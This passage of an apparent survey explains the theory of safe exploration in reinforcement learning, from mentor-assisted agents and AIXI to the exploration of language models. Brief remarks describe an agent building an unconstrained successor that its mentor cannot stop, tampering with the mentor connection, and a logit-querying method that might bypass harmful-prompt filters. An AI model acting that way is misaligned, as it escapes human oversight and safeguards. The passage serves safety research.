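In an MDP, local generalization must hold for transitions. If using the mentor's answer for one state in another would lead somewhere completely different from the right answer there, the two states must be at least 1/L apart. In the example, with L = 1, only the two ends of the line are that far apart, so the environment contains almost no sharp choices. With L = 10, such states can be as close as 0.1, but the regret bound is ten times larger, and bringing it back to 0.05 per step takes 10,000 times as many steps.

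Distances between raw camera images are unsuitable here, as in the smooth settings. Plaut and colleagues point out, though, that the agent only needs to measure how far the current state is from states it has asked about. It doesn't need to know L or construct a better description of its situation. But it has to measure the distance perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector remains an open problem.

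A small error in the detector can undo the guarantee. In the example, up to 500 mistakes are acceptable because each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. If the detector wrongly classified as familiar 1 percent of the states where these mistakes happen, five of the mistakes would have no limit on their danger, and any one could be fatal. Experiments with real detectors have been encouraging but not conclusive. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, explores whether asking for help when uncertain can protect an agent that has learned the wrong goal in training. It concludes that this mostly works, but that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

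Smoothness is also a demanding assumption in an MDP, because it limits how predictable the next state can be. Suppose a robot's next position is always within a region with a baseline probability of one in a million. Then 1/σ is at least a million. With n = 1 and L = 1, the regret bound falls below the trivial loss of 1 per step only after 10^24 steps. An agent in a nearly deterministic world therefore needs a policy class with finite Littlestone dimension, which even the class of simple thresholds doesn't have.

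### How long the agent has to keep asking

Ignoring constants, the agent asks the mentor on a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of steps. This fraction falls to 1 percent when T = 10^(4n+4).

| Dimensions | Questions grow as | Steps until 10% are questions | Steps until 1% are questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10^12 | 10^24 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 | 10^44 |

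An agent that acts ten times a second completes 10^8 steps in about four months and 10^12 in about 3,200 years. In ten dimensions, it would in practice keep asking the mentor often for as long as it ran.

Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, even though it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. In both cases, the agent has to cover a continuous space with data. The agent with a mentor starts with no data and learns only from its questions, so a set of recorded examples might considerably reduce the number it has to ask.

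The theorem allows an unbounded state space, but its bound on the number of questions is sublinear only if the diameter of the set of states the agent visits grows slowly enough. If the agent's state drifts like a random walk, the diameter grows as √T. In two dimensions, the square of the diameter is then of order T, so the bound isn't sublinear for any choice of r. An agent that keeps meeting new kinds of situations may have to keep asking about them.

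### How much of the safety comes from the mentor

One could object that these agents are safe only because the mentor already knows how to be safe. Kosoy (2017) concedes a version of this point in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. Because the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, the theory does not cover using AI to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves.

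In an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy replies that every learner needs some outside knowledge, as Heaven or Hell illustrates. Plaut, Zhu and Russell agree, and add that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

This reply is convincing, though limited. Someone also had to supply the knowledge in the safe baseline policies and initial safe sets of earlier settings. A mentor can supply such knowledge on demand, only for situations the agent meets, and need not be able to write it down. Kosoy's essay also shows that the mentor need not be certain about the environment. Under further conditions on how the mentor acts, the agent still learns to do as well as the mentor's beliefs allow.

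However, the reply does not show that a good enough mentor exists. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor that acts on every step, even when the agent doesn't ask. For the mentor to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 million steps, its risk per step must be about one in a billion. At a risk of one in 10,000, the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, and so would an agent that matched it. Since questions become rare only in long runs, the guarantee is most useful with a mentor whose reliability would be very hard to verify.

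Kosoy's conditions are weaker on performance but not on safety, and they must hold in every state the agent could bring about. Suppose the agent asks for help halfway through a chemical process of its own design. A chemist who is careful with familiar procedures may not know which next step is safe, or even how to stop. It may be part of the solution for the agent to record its reasoning in a form the mentor can follow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

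The agent might also reach a state in which the mentor is no longer reliable, for example because someone has tampered with the connection between them. Kosoy allows for such corrupt states and obtains a regret bound of the same order. The proof assumes that the mentor, besides keeping the agent out of traps, never takes an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. It also assumes that some nearly optimal action always avoids corruption.

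## Unrestricted environments and Bayesian agents with a simplicity prior

The guarantees with a mentor still assume that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. Many real situations have no such compact summary. For example, a business partner may turn down a deal because the agent broke a promise three years ago, even though nothing in the agent's present surroundings shows that it did.

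The most general approach lets the environment depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is then any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on the history and the current action. It never resets, its behaviour may change over time, and no history occurs twice, because every step adds to it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent correctly says whether the current step number is prime or composite, and 0 otherwise.

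### The universal prior and AIXI

The agent still needs a class of candidate models, and the usual choice is every environment that a computer program can simulate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that if computers can simulate all physical processes with finite resources, as most researchers accept, this class contains every environment that could physically exist. Realizability, a demanding assumption in the earlier settings, is then a very weak assumption.

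The class is infinite, so the agent cannot give all its members equal probability. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, favours simple environments. It gives environment ν a weight of

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that starts from this prior, updates it with Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

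Such an agent quickly learns to predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate a result that bounds the number of wrong predictions about any deterministic computable sequence by a multiple of its Kolmogorov complexity. The bound therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, whereas the earlier bounds depended on the number of states or dimensions. But the guarantee for AIXI covers only the results of actions it takes, so it may remain wrong forever about the results of actions it avoids.

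### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2, it gives 0 forever. The agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. At the start, the second action has a 25 percent chance of already giving 1, so trying it once is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from playing safe. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent plays safe from then on, even if the second action starts giving 1 at step 1,000.

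A badly chosen prior can stop exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as always pulling arm A, and imagine a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the agent departs from it. They construct a prior that gives this world about 91 percent of the probability and the ordinary universal prior the rest. While the agent follows the policy, both parts make the same predictions, so the data never change the 91 percent. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.09, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. The prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. It corresponds to measuring program length in an unusual programming language.

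Whether AIXI avoids traps therefore depends on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling), can fix AIXI's failure to become optimal. Cohen and colleagues show that this exploration has a drawback.

### Agents that must try everything

Their theorem is about asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between how well it does and the best it could still do goes to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over time.

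Suppose an autopilot has flown into storm clouds twice and will never do so again, although clouds keep appearing. There is a computable world that matches the real one until the third flight into a cloud, then gives the maximum reward of 1 forever. Because the autopilot never makes that third flight, its history would be the same in both worlds. In the imaginary world, each time it avoids a cloud it gets less than the value of 1 it could have had by flying in, so its shortfall never vanishes. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must therefore fly into a third cloud, and by the same argument into a fourth. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to show that such an agent carries out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often, from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

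If each flight into a cloud has at least a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash, the autopilot's chance of surviving 1,000 of them is at most about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. The theorem states that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if some plan of fixed length, started from a situation that keeps recurring, would cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only events that are accessible on a positive fraction of all steps.

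### When the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that the real environment has no heaven, meaning that the value of the agent's situation never approaches 1. This assumption is mild, since even an agent that receives a reward of 1 on 99 of every 100 steps and 0 on the other meets it. With a discount factor of 0.99, that agent's value never rises above 0.995. If the assumption fails, an agent might recognise that it has nothing left to gain and stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, including one based on Thompson sampling, keep trying everything even when the assumption fails.

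The word "incapacitated" is more open to question. If engineers fenced off every hazard, destruction would become inaccessible, and the agent would count as incapacitated under the theorem even though it was only safe. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, but argue that for a person or an autopilot, being unable to reach destruction would mean a huge loss of ability. That is plausible for agents with a lot of control over the physical world, but it isn't part of the proof.

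One could also object that no agent needs to be optimal in every computable world. In a discussion of the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader argued that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force an agent to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does suggest a way to avoid the result, since the proof works only if the class of worlds includes the one in which the third cloud leads to heaven. Linear and smooth models exclude such worlds, but an agent that relies on them is again at risk if the true world is outside its class.

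Another reader asked why agents should not simply be Bayes-optimal, like AIXI. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal doesn't help much in predicting how much it will explore. Cohen advises leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party.

Cohen and colleagues' paper describes an agent called Mentee that does this. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, who acts in its place, and it defers more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap, with a mentor who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward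 than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. However, only its exploration is safe, and it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward based on a wrong prediction.

### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this remaining danger. Its agent ranks world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent randomly samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs. The mentor acts if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0 whatever it does.

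Consider an event E that has never happened, and a world-model that matches the truth until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. No data can count against this model before E happens, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the model always remains among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

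(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

The designers need not know what E is, and the mentor need not be able to recognise it, as long as the mentor would not cause it. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. With w = 0.1 and c = 10^(−6), keeping the risk below 1 percent requires a β of 0.999999999. With the same c and risk limit, if the true environment has a 1,000-bit program and the agent starts from the universal prior, 1 − β must be about 10^(−309). Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the agent for an initial period, which would provide enough data to make w quite large.

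As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero, but the theorems give no bound on how long either takes.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar results with a simpler agent and add a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Every reward the agent receives is near the top of this range, so it comes to expect similar rewards and has little to gain from trying anything new.

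Suppose L = 999 and an agent expects a value of 0.8 from its usual behaviour. A new plan would raise this to 1, but has a probability q of leading to a value of −999 forever. The plan's expected value is 1 − 1,000q, so the agent prefers it only if q is below 0.0002.

Apart from its wider reward range, the agent plans like AIXI. On each step, one of two rules can hand control to a mentor:

- If even the best available policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, this happens whenever the agent sees at least a 0.2 percent chance of −999 forever from now on, whatever it does.
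- Otherwise, with probability η(t) at step t, the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for the next H(t) steps.

The second rule lets the agent learn what its mentors can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen set

η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a rollout at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and everything after it carries only about 10 percent of the weight in the agent's plans. The rollouts lengthen over time so that this remainder shrinks to zero.

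The agent acts for about 1/η(t) steps on average between rollouts. At step one million, that means it takes about 100 steps for every 230 a mentor takes, so mentors act about 70 percent of the time. The table counts only scheduled rollouts, not handovers for safety.

| Step | Time at ten steps a second | Rollout length | Chance of starting one | Share of steps taken by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
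| 10^3 | 100 seconds | 115 | 10% | 93% |
| 10^6 | 28 hours | 230 | 1% | 70% |
| 10^9 | 3 years | 345 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10^12 | 3,200 years | 461 | 0.01% | 4% |

These shares depend heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. With γ = 0.9999, rollouts are a hundred times longer, and mentors still take about 82 percent of the steps at step 10^12. The shares don't depend on the number of dimensions, unlike those for Plaut and colleagues' agent.

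### What the agent achieves

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that convergence guarantees are hard to prove without simplifications such as the Markov property, the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant. Ebtekar and Cohen nevertheless prove one, assuming that real rewards are never negative. Over the first T steps, the number of steps on which the agent falls short of its best mentor by more than a given fixed amount grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for every ε above 0.

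Each comparison starts from the history the agent has actually produced. This standard is weaker than the one Plaut and colleagues use, because an agent already in Hell meets it. The safety theorem deals with avoiding Hell instead.

The constants are also large. With a single mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true environment whose program is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the average squared shortfall falls below its trivial value of 1 only after about 2 × 10^28 steps.

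Handovers for safety are rarer. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

which comes to about 69 million in this example, however long the agent runs. The limit exists because the agent hands over only when it gives some weight to negative rewards. Each time they fail to appear, the evidence for the true environment grows, and ln(1/w) limits how often the agent can be wrong in this way.

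### Stopping complexity and the safety theorem

The agent should hand over when its situation is new, but every history is new in some respect. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore measure novelty by stopping complexity, a concept due to Vovk and Pavlovic. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the concept with directions to a driver. "Take exit 5,387" needs more digits the farther away the exit is, while "take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short wherever the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver passing an exit cannot know whether it is the last one before the bridge.

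The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end. A low value means that something easy to describe has just happened for the first time. Otherwise, the shortest program may be little shorter than one that counts the steps. The stopping probability M is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt exactly at the end of the history. Along any one history, these probabilities sum to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have an M of 0.001 or more.

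The safety theorem states that, for some constant C, a mentor acts whenever M is at least C/(L + 1), and the agent, when it acts for itself, never chooses an action that would raise M to that level. The proof combines any program that halts at the present moment with any world-model that fits the past. The result is a world that has behaved normally until now and gives a reward of −L forever after. The agent assigns such worlds a total probability proportional to M, and if M is large enough, they lower the expected value to −1.

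This construction is the same as in the proof about storm clouds, except that hell replaces heaven. In that proof, the agent is forced to try an untried action because the world might change afterward, but here that possibility deters the agent because the prior contains losses far larger than any possible gain.

For an event E whose occurrence a program of K(E) bits can detect from the history, the theorem implies that if

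L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C′),

with C′ another constant, the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. In Heaven or Hell, opening a door is an event with a very short description. With a large enough L, the agent waits outside until a mentor opens one.

A mentor's mistake weakens this protection. If L is exactly at the threshold, the theorem no longer covers E once it has happened. If L is 1,000 times higher, the agent will not cause any of the first 36 occurrences, but the theorem does not rule out the agent causing the 37th.

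Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one does not contain the weight of the true environment, so the environment can be complex as long as the danger has a short description. But each additional bit in that description doubles the required L. The bound on the average squared shortfall grows as L² and shrinks only as T^(−1/3), so each additional bit multiplies the number of steps needed for the same performance guarantee by 64, and ten additional bits multiply it by about 10^18.

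### What replaces states and resets

These results rest on three assumptions, and they need no Markov states, resets, limit on dimension or measure of similarity. First, the true environment must have positive prior weight, which is easy to satisfy when the class contains every computable environment. Second, the mentors must be safe, including in situations the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor takes over after other policies have acted, and that whether this assumption is feasible needs study. Third, the dangers must be simple to describe.

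The last assumption is probably the hardest to judge. A short description has to exist in terms of the agent's actions and observations, though nobody has to write it. "The agent has switched off its own camera" probably has a short description, but for an agent that sees through a camera, "the agent has injured someone" may require a program that can recognise people and injuries. If the shortest such program has a million bits, L must be at least 2^1,000,000, and the performance guarantee becomes meaningless. A smaller L may still deter the agent from many of the actions that lead to injuries, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

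The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. It will never be the first to achieve something that is simple to describe but beyond any mentor's ability, even if success at a task requires it. Ebtekar and Cohen also mention that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

Finally, nobody can run these agents exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that, at least for some choices of programming language, finding AIXI's actions is as hard as deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in general. Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a smaller class of models that run within set limits on time and memory. It is then protected only against events that a program can detect within similar limits, and the computation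 is still intractable unless the class is very simple.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet-scale data can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine learning methods might be adapted to their agent if neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method. However, the safety theorem requires the agent to give enough weight to worlds in which everything changes after some new event. A trained network may predict well without giving such worlds any weight, because they never occur in its training data.

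## Language models trained by exploration from a base model

A language model that only answers prompts cannot enter a trap while it trains, because developers can score its answer, discard the answer, and start again from the same prompt. The problem is therefore a bandit in which each action is a complete answer. The difficulty is the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^100 possible answers of 20 tokens.

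Training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict large amounts of text and so gives most of its probability to answers that at least make sense. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how strongly exploration depends on this prior learning.

### The coverage coefficient

In their setting, the learner maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. Its policies have the form

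π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, φ(x, y) a list of d features, and θ the weights that the learner adjusts. These linear softmax policies correspond to a network in which only the last layer changes during training. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best policy π* also has this form, so realizability holds.

The coverage coefficient is

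C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

Coverability uses a similar ratio, but with the best possible data distribution in place of the base model's.

Suppose a prompt has one right answer, which earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and the base model gives the right answer once in a million samples. Moving all the probability to this answer incurs a penalty of β·ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β, which is smaller than the reward only if β is below about 0.072. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives the right answer 99.8 percent of the time, and C is about 998,000. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives it only 2.2 percent of the time, and C is about 21,600. C is at most exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

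### Fewer scores, but not fewer samples

A learner explores passively when it samples from its current model and waits for a good answer to appear. Online DPO, a common method of this kind, needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) scored answers. In the example with β = 0.05, that is about a million scores for one prompt, which is too many if people have to provide them.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with an algorithm called XPO, which builds on DPO. DPO learns from comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. It treats β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities as the model's estimate of that answer's reward, up to a constant for each prompt. XPO adds one term to DPO's training objective that lowers the probability of answers drawn from the base model. Because the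 comparisons constrain the estimated rewards, this amounts to assuming that the best achievable value is high, which is a form of optimism.

For a fixed range of rewards, XPO finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of comparisons of order (coverability × log of the class size)/ε². Xie and colleagues show how much this can improve on Online DPO, using a problem with only two possible answers and coverability of at most 2. With β = 0.01, Online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best policy for 134,000 rounds. For linear softmax policies, XPO's bound is of order d²/ε², or 40,000 for ten features and ε = 0.05, whether or not the base model covers the right answer.

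XPO's extra term makes the training objective non-convex, so it is unclear how to find its minimum efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that some computational cost is unavoidable. They measure computation by the number of answers a learner samples, from the base model or from any other policy in the class. For rewards of at most 1 and at least 1/β³ features, a learner that scores far fewer answers than exist must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples at least of the order of

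min( C, exp(1/(2β)) ).

With β = 0.05, the second term is smaller and gives about 22,000 samples. With β = 0.035, the minimum is C, about a million.

The proof uses a problem with a single good answer, which is hidden from the learner. A policy is unlikely to produce that answer unless its weights point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can either search through the directions, whose number grows exponentially with the dimension d, or sample from the base model until the answer appears. With good features, the learner can therefore do without most of the scores, but it still needs the samples.

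### SpannerSampling

The same paper gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and a number of samples polynomial in C. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of answers from the base model and requests scores for a pair only if the difference between the two answers' features points in a direction that the pairs scored so far do not cover well. As in the bound on the eluder dimension of linear functions, only a limited number of pairs can meet this condition, so the number of scores stays bounded however many pairs the algorithm draws.

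In the second phase, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It fits a linear reward function to all the scores so far.
2. It draws answers from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward, until it has kept one.
3. It scores that answer along with a fresh answer from the base model, and adds both to the data.

In the second step, the algorithm sets the estimate to zero for any answer whose features the first phase did not cover. Otherwise, an overestimate for some strange answer could make it search for something much rarer than the best policy requires.

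Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of scores is at most

n = (R²/β) · d² / min(ε, β),

and the number of samples is at most C·(R²/β²)·n². In the one-in-a-million example, with ten features and β = ε = 0.05, n is 40,000 instead of a million. But the bound on samples is about 6 × 10^17, so the algorithm would be practical only if the true number were far lower. Even after training, the policy draws about C samples from the base model for every answer it gives.

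Foster and colleagues show that training a model to produce good answers directly does not solve the exploration problem for linear softmax policies, although it would take less computation. Assuming a standard conjecture about computation time, no algorithm that explores only with policies from this class can be efficient in both data and running time. XPO explores in this way, so it has no efficient implementation in general.

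Exploring one step at a time can help much more. Suppose an answer consists of 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then gets the whole answer right about once in a million samples, but the probability of each correct step only has to double. A second algorithm explores from partial answers, and the work it needs depends on the largest factor by which any single step's probability must rise, here 2. It requires the best policy to be linear softmax at every step, which does not follow from linear rewards. It also returns to earlier partial answers, which is easy with text because the learner can feed the same words in again. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) studies how different kinds of access to the model change what a learner can do efficiently.

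### How training can lose coverage

Most developers train with descendants of REINFORCE rather than with SpannerSampling. REINFORCE samples answers from the current model and makes those with high rewards more likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can destroy the base model's coverage. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least once in six samples, but REINFORCE makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, while the average reward keeps rising.

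This can happen because REINFORCE raises an answer's score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage over the average. A common answer that is nearly as good as the best one therefore gains faster and takes probability from the best answer. Penalizing distance from the base model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow good final performance also allows the model to shift toward the common answer first.

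The remedy is to regularly reset the penalty's reference to the most recent policy. If the learner could solve each round exactly, and each round multiplied the odds of a right answer by e, a right answer that started with a probability of one in a million would reach 55 percent after 14 rounds. In practice, the learner has to estimate each step from samples, and early on almost none of them are right. For linear softmax policies, the bound of Huang and colleagues is of order C′·d/ε³ samples, where C′ is the average number of base-model samples needed to find a best answer. In the example, this is 8 × 10^10 samples, leaving out constants. Resets therefore preserve the base model's coverage, but the learner still needs many samples if that coverage is poor.

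### Low-rank structure in real models

These theorems assume that a moderate number of features captures what matters about an answer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for such structure in the models' outputs. They built tables with a row for each beginning of a text and columns for possible continuations, and filled them with centred logarithms of the model's next-token probabilities. If a table has low rank, each row is approximately a weighted sum of a few others.

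The size of the table's i-th component (its singular value) falls roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most of the models tested. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy however large the table is, whereas below 1/2 the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table's size. α was 0.536 for a trained 7-billion-parameter model and 0.374 for a smaller, untrained one, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

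However, a fixed rank can still be very large. If the power law with exponent 0.536 continued forever, capturing half the table's squared size would take a rank of about 9,000, and capturing 90 percent would take about 40 trillion. Most of the remaining detail may not matter for predicting text, and Golowich and colleagues found that the approximation preserves useful information. They queried a model only on nonsensical texts and combined the results to generate continuations of a prompt. This came closer to the model's real predictions than an earlier training checkpoint did. They also note that this method might bypass filters that block harmful prompts.

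*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this work and proves that a learner can efficiently reconstruct models with exactly this structure. Both papers concern the probabilities of texts, but the theory of exploration also requires rewards to be linear in the features. A model could predict proofs well even if no simple combination of its features separates valid proofs from invalid ones.

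### Exploration based on a model's own features

Better evidence that the features are useful for exploration comes from Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. Their method, RepExp, describes each answer by a vector h, the average of the model's last-layer activations over the answer's tokens. The answer's novelty is

hᵀ · (λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹ · h,

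where the sum runs over the answers already chosen, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1 and vectors of length 1, a new direction has a novelty of 1. After one answer in that direction, the novelty falls to 1/2, and after two to 1/3.

In the first set of experiments, the model generated a large pool of answers, and RepExp selected which ones to check. For one model with 14 billion parameters, this made checking more than 50 percent more efficient on three of the mathematics tasks and one programming task. In a test on protein sequences, RepExp found a plausible sequence after 6.7 checks on average, compared with 240 for random selection. The benefit depended on the quality of the features, and the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. RepExp reduces only the number of checks, since the model still has to generate the whole pool. This matches the theory's distinction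 between scores and samples.

The second set of experiments added the novelty score to the reward during training. The resulting model solved as many problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without the novelty score solved with 256. Its answers were also less likely under the base model, whereas ordinary training shifted answers towards those the base model was already likely to produce.

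### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If training only made the base model's good answers more frequent, the base model's coverage would limit what exploration could achieve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why coverage should matter. In GRPO, a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of 16 and a success rate of one in a million, about 62,500 groups fail before the first success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal result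 that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

Several experiments fit this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Cai and colleagues trained five models in the ordinary way and found that pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

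The effect varies between models. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) reports that training lowered pass@256 from 51 to 48 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters but left it almost unchanged, at 63 and 64 percent, for one with 4 billion. About a fifth of the larger base model's answers hit the length limit, so the comparison at that size partly measured how concisely the models wrote.

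*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced most of a trained model's improvement to a small share of the tokens in its answers. Training raised the model's success rate on 120 AIME problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. The base model recovered 90.5 percent of this gain when its token was replaced with the trained model's wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent, while sampling more heavily from the answers it already preferred recovered nothing. Mixing the two models' tokens also gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model alone, at 67.5 against 61.4 percent. A good answer may therefore be rare as a whole even if it differs from what the base model usually writes at only a few points, and this is where step-by-step exploration should help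 most.

Outside help can further extend the range of problems a model can solve. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems that the base model rarely or never solved, trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. The final model's pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base model's. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that ordinary training also lets models that use tools solve more problems when given many attempts.

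However, failing 256 attempts does not show that the base model cannot produce an answer. If the base model gives the right answer once in a thousand samples, it will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. These experiments show that training can make rare successes common, and that passive training often reduces the variety of answers when it does so. It is still unknown whether training can produce answers that the base model would practically never give.

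### Keeping every policy within safety limits

None of these methods limits what the model may write while it explores, and a bonus for novelty makes unusual answers more common. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) add such limits in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their harmlessness constraints apply to every policy used during training, including the slightly altered ones that the algorithm tries out to decide how to improve.

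Their algorithm maximizes

(expected helpfulness) + η·Σ log(margin),

where each margin is the amount by which the policy's expected harmlessness exceeds a required level. The logarithm acts as a barrier. With η = 0.01, the pull away from the limit has a strength of 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 and a strength of 1 at a margin of 0.01.

The algorithm estimates the margins by asking judges whether individual answers are harmless enough. It finds a direction of improvement by changing the model's parameters slightly in random directions and asking the judges to compare the answers from before and after each change. It then takes a pessimistic estimate of each margin and limits its step so that no margin can fall by more than half.

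The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **A safe starting model.** The initial model must meet every constraint with some slack.
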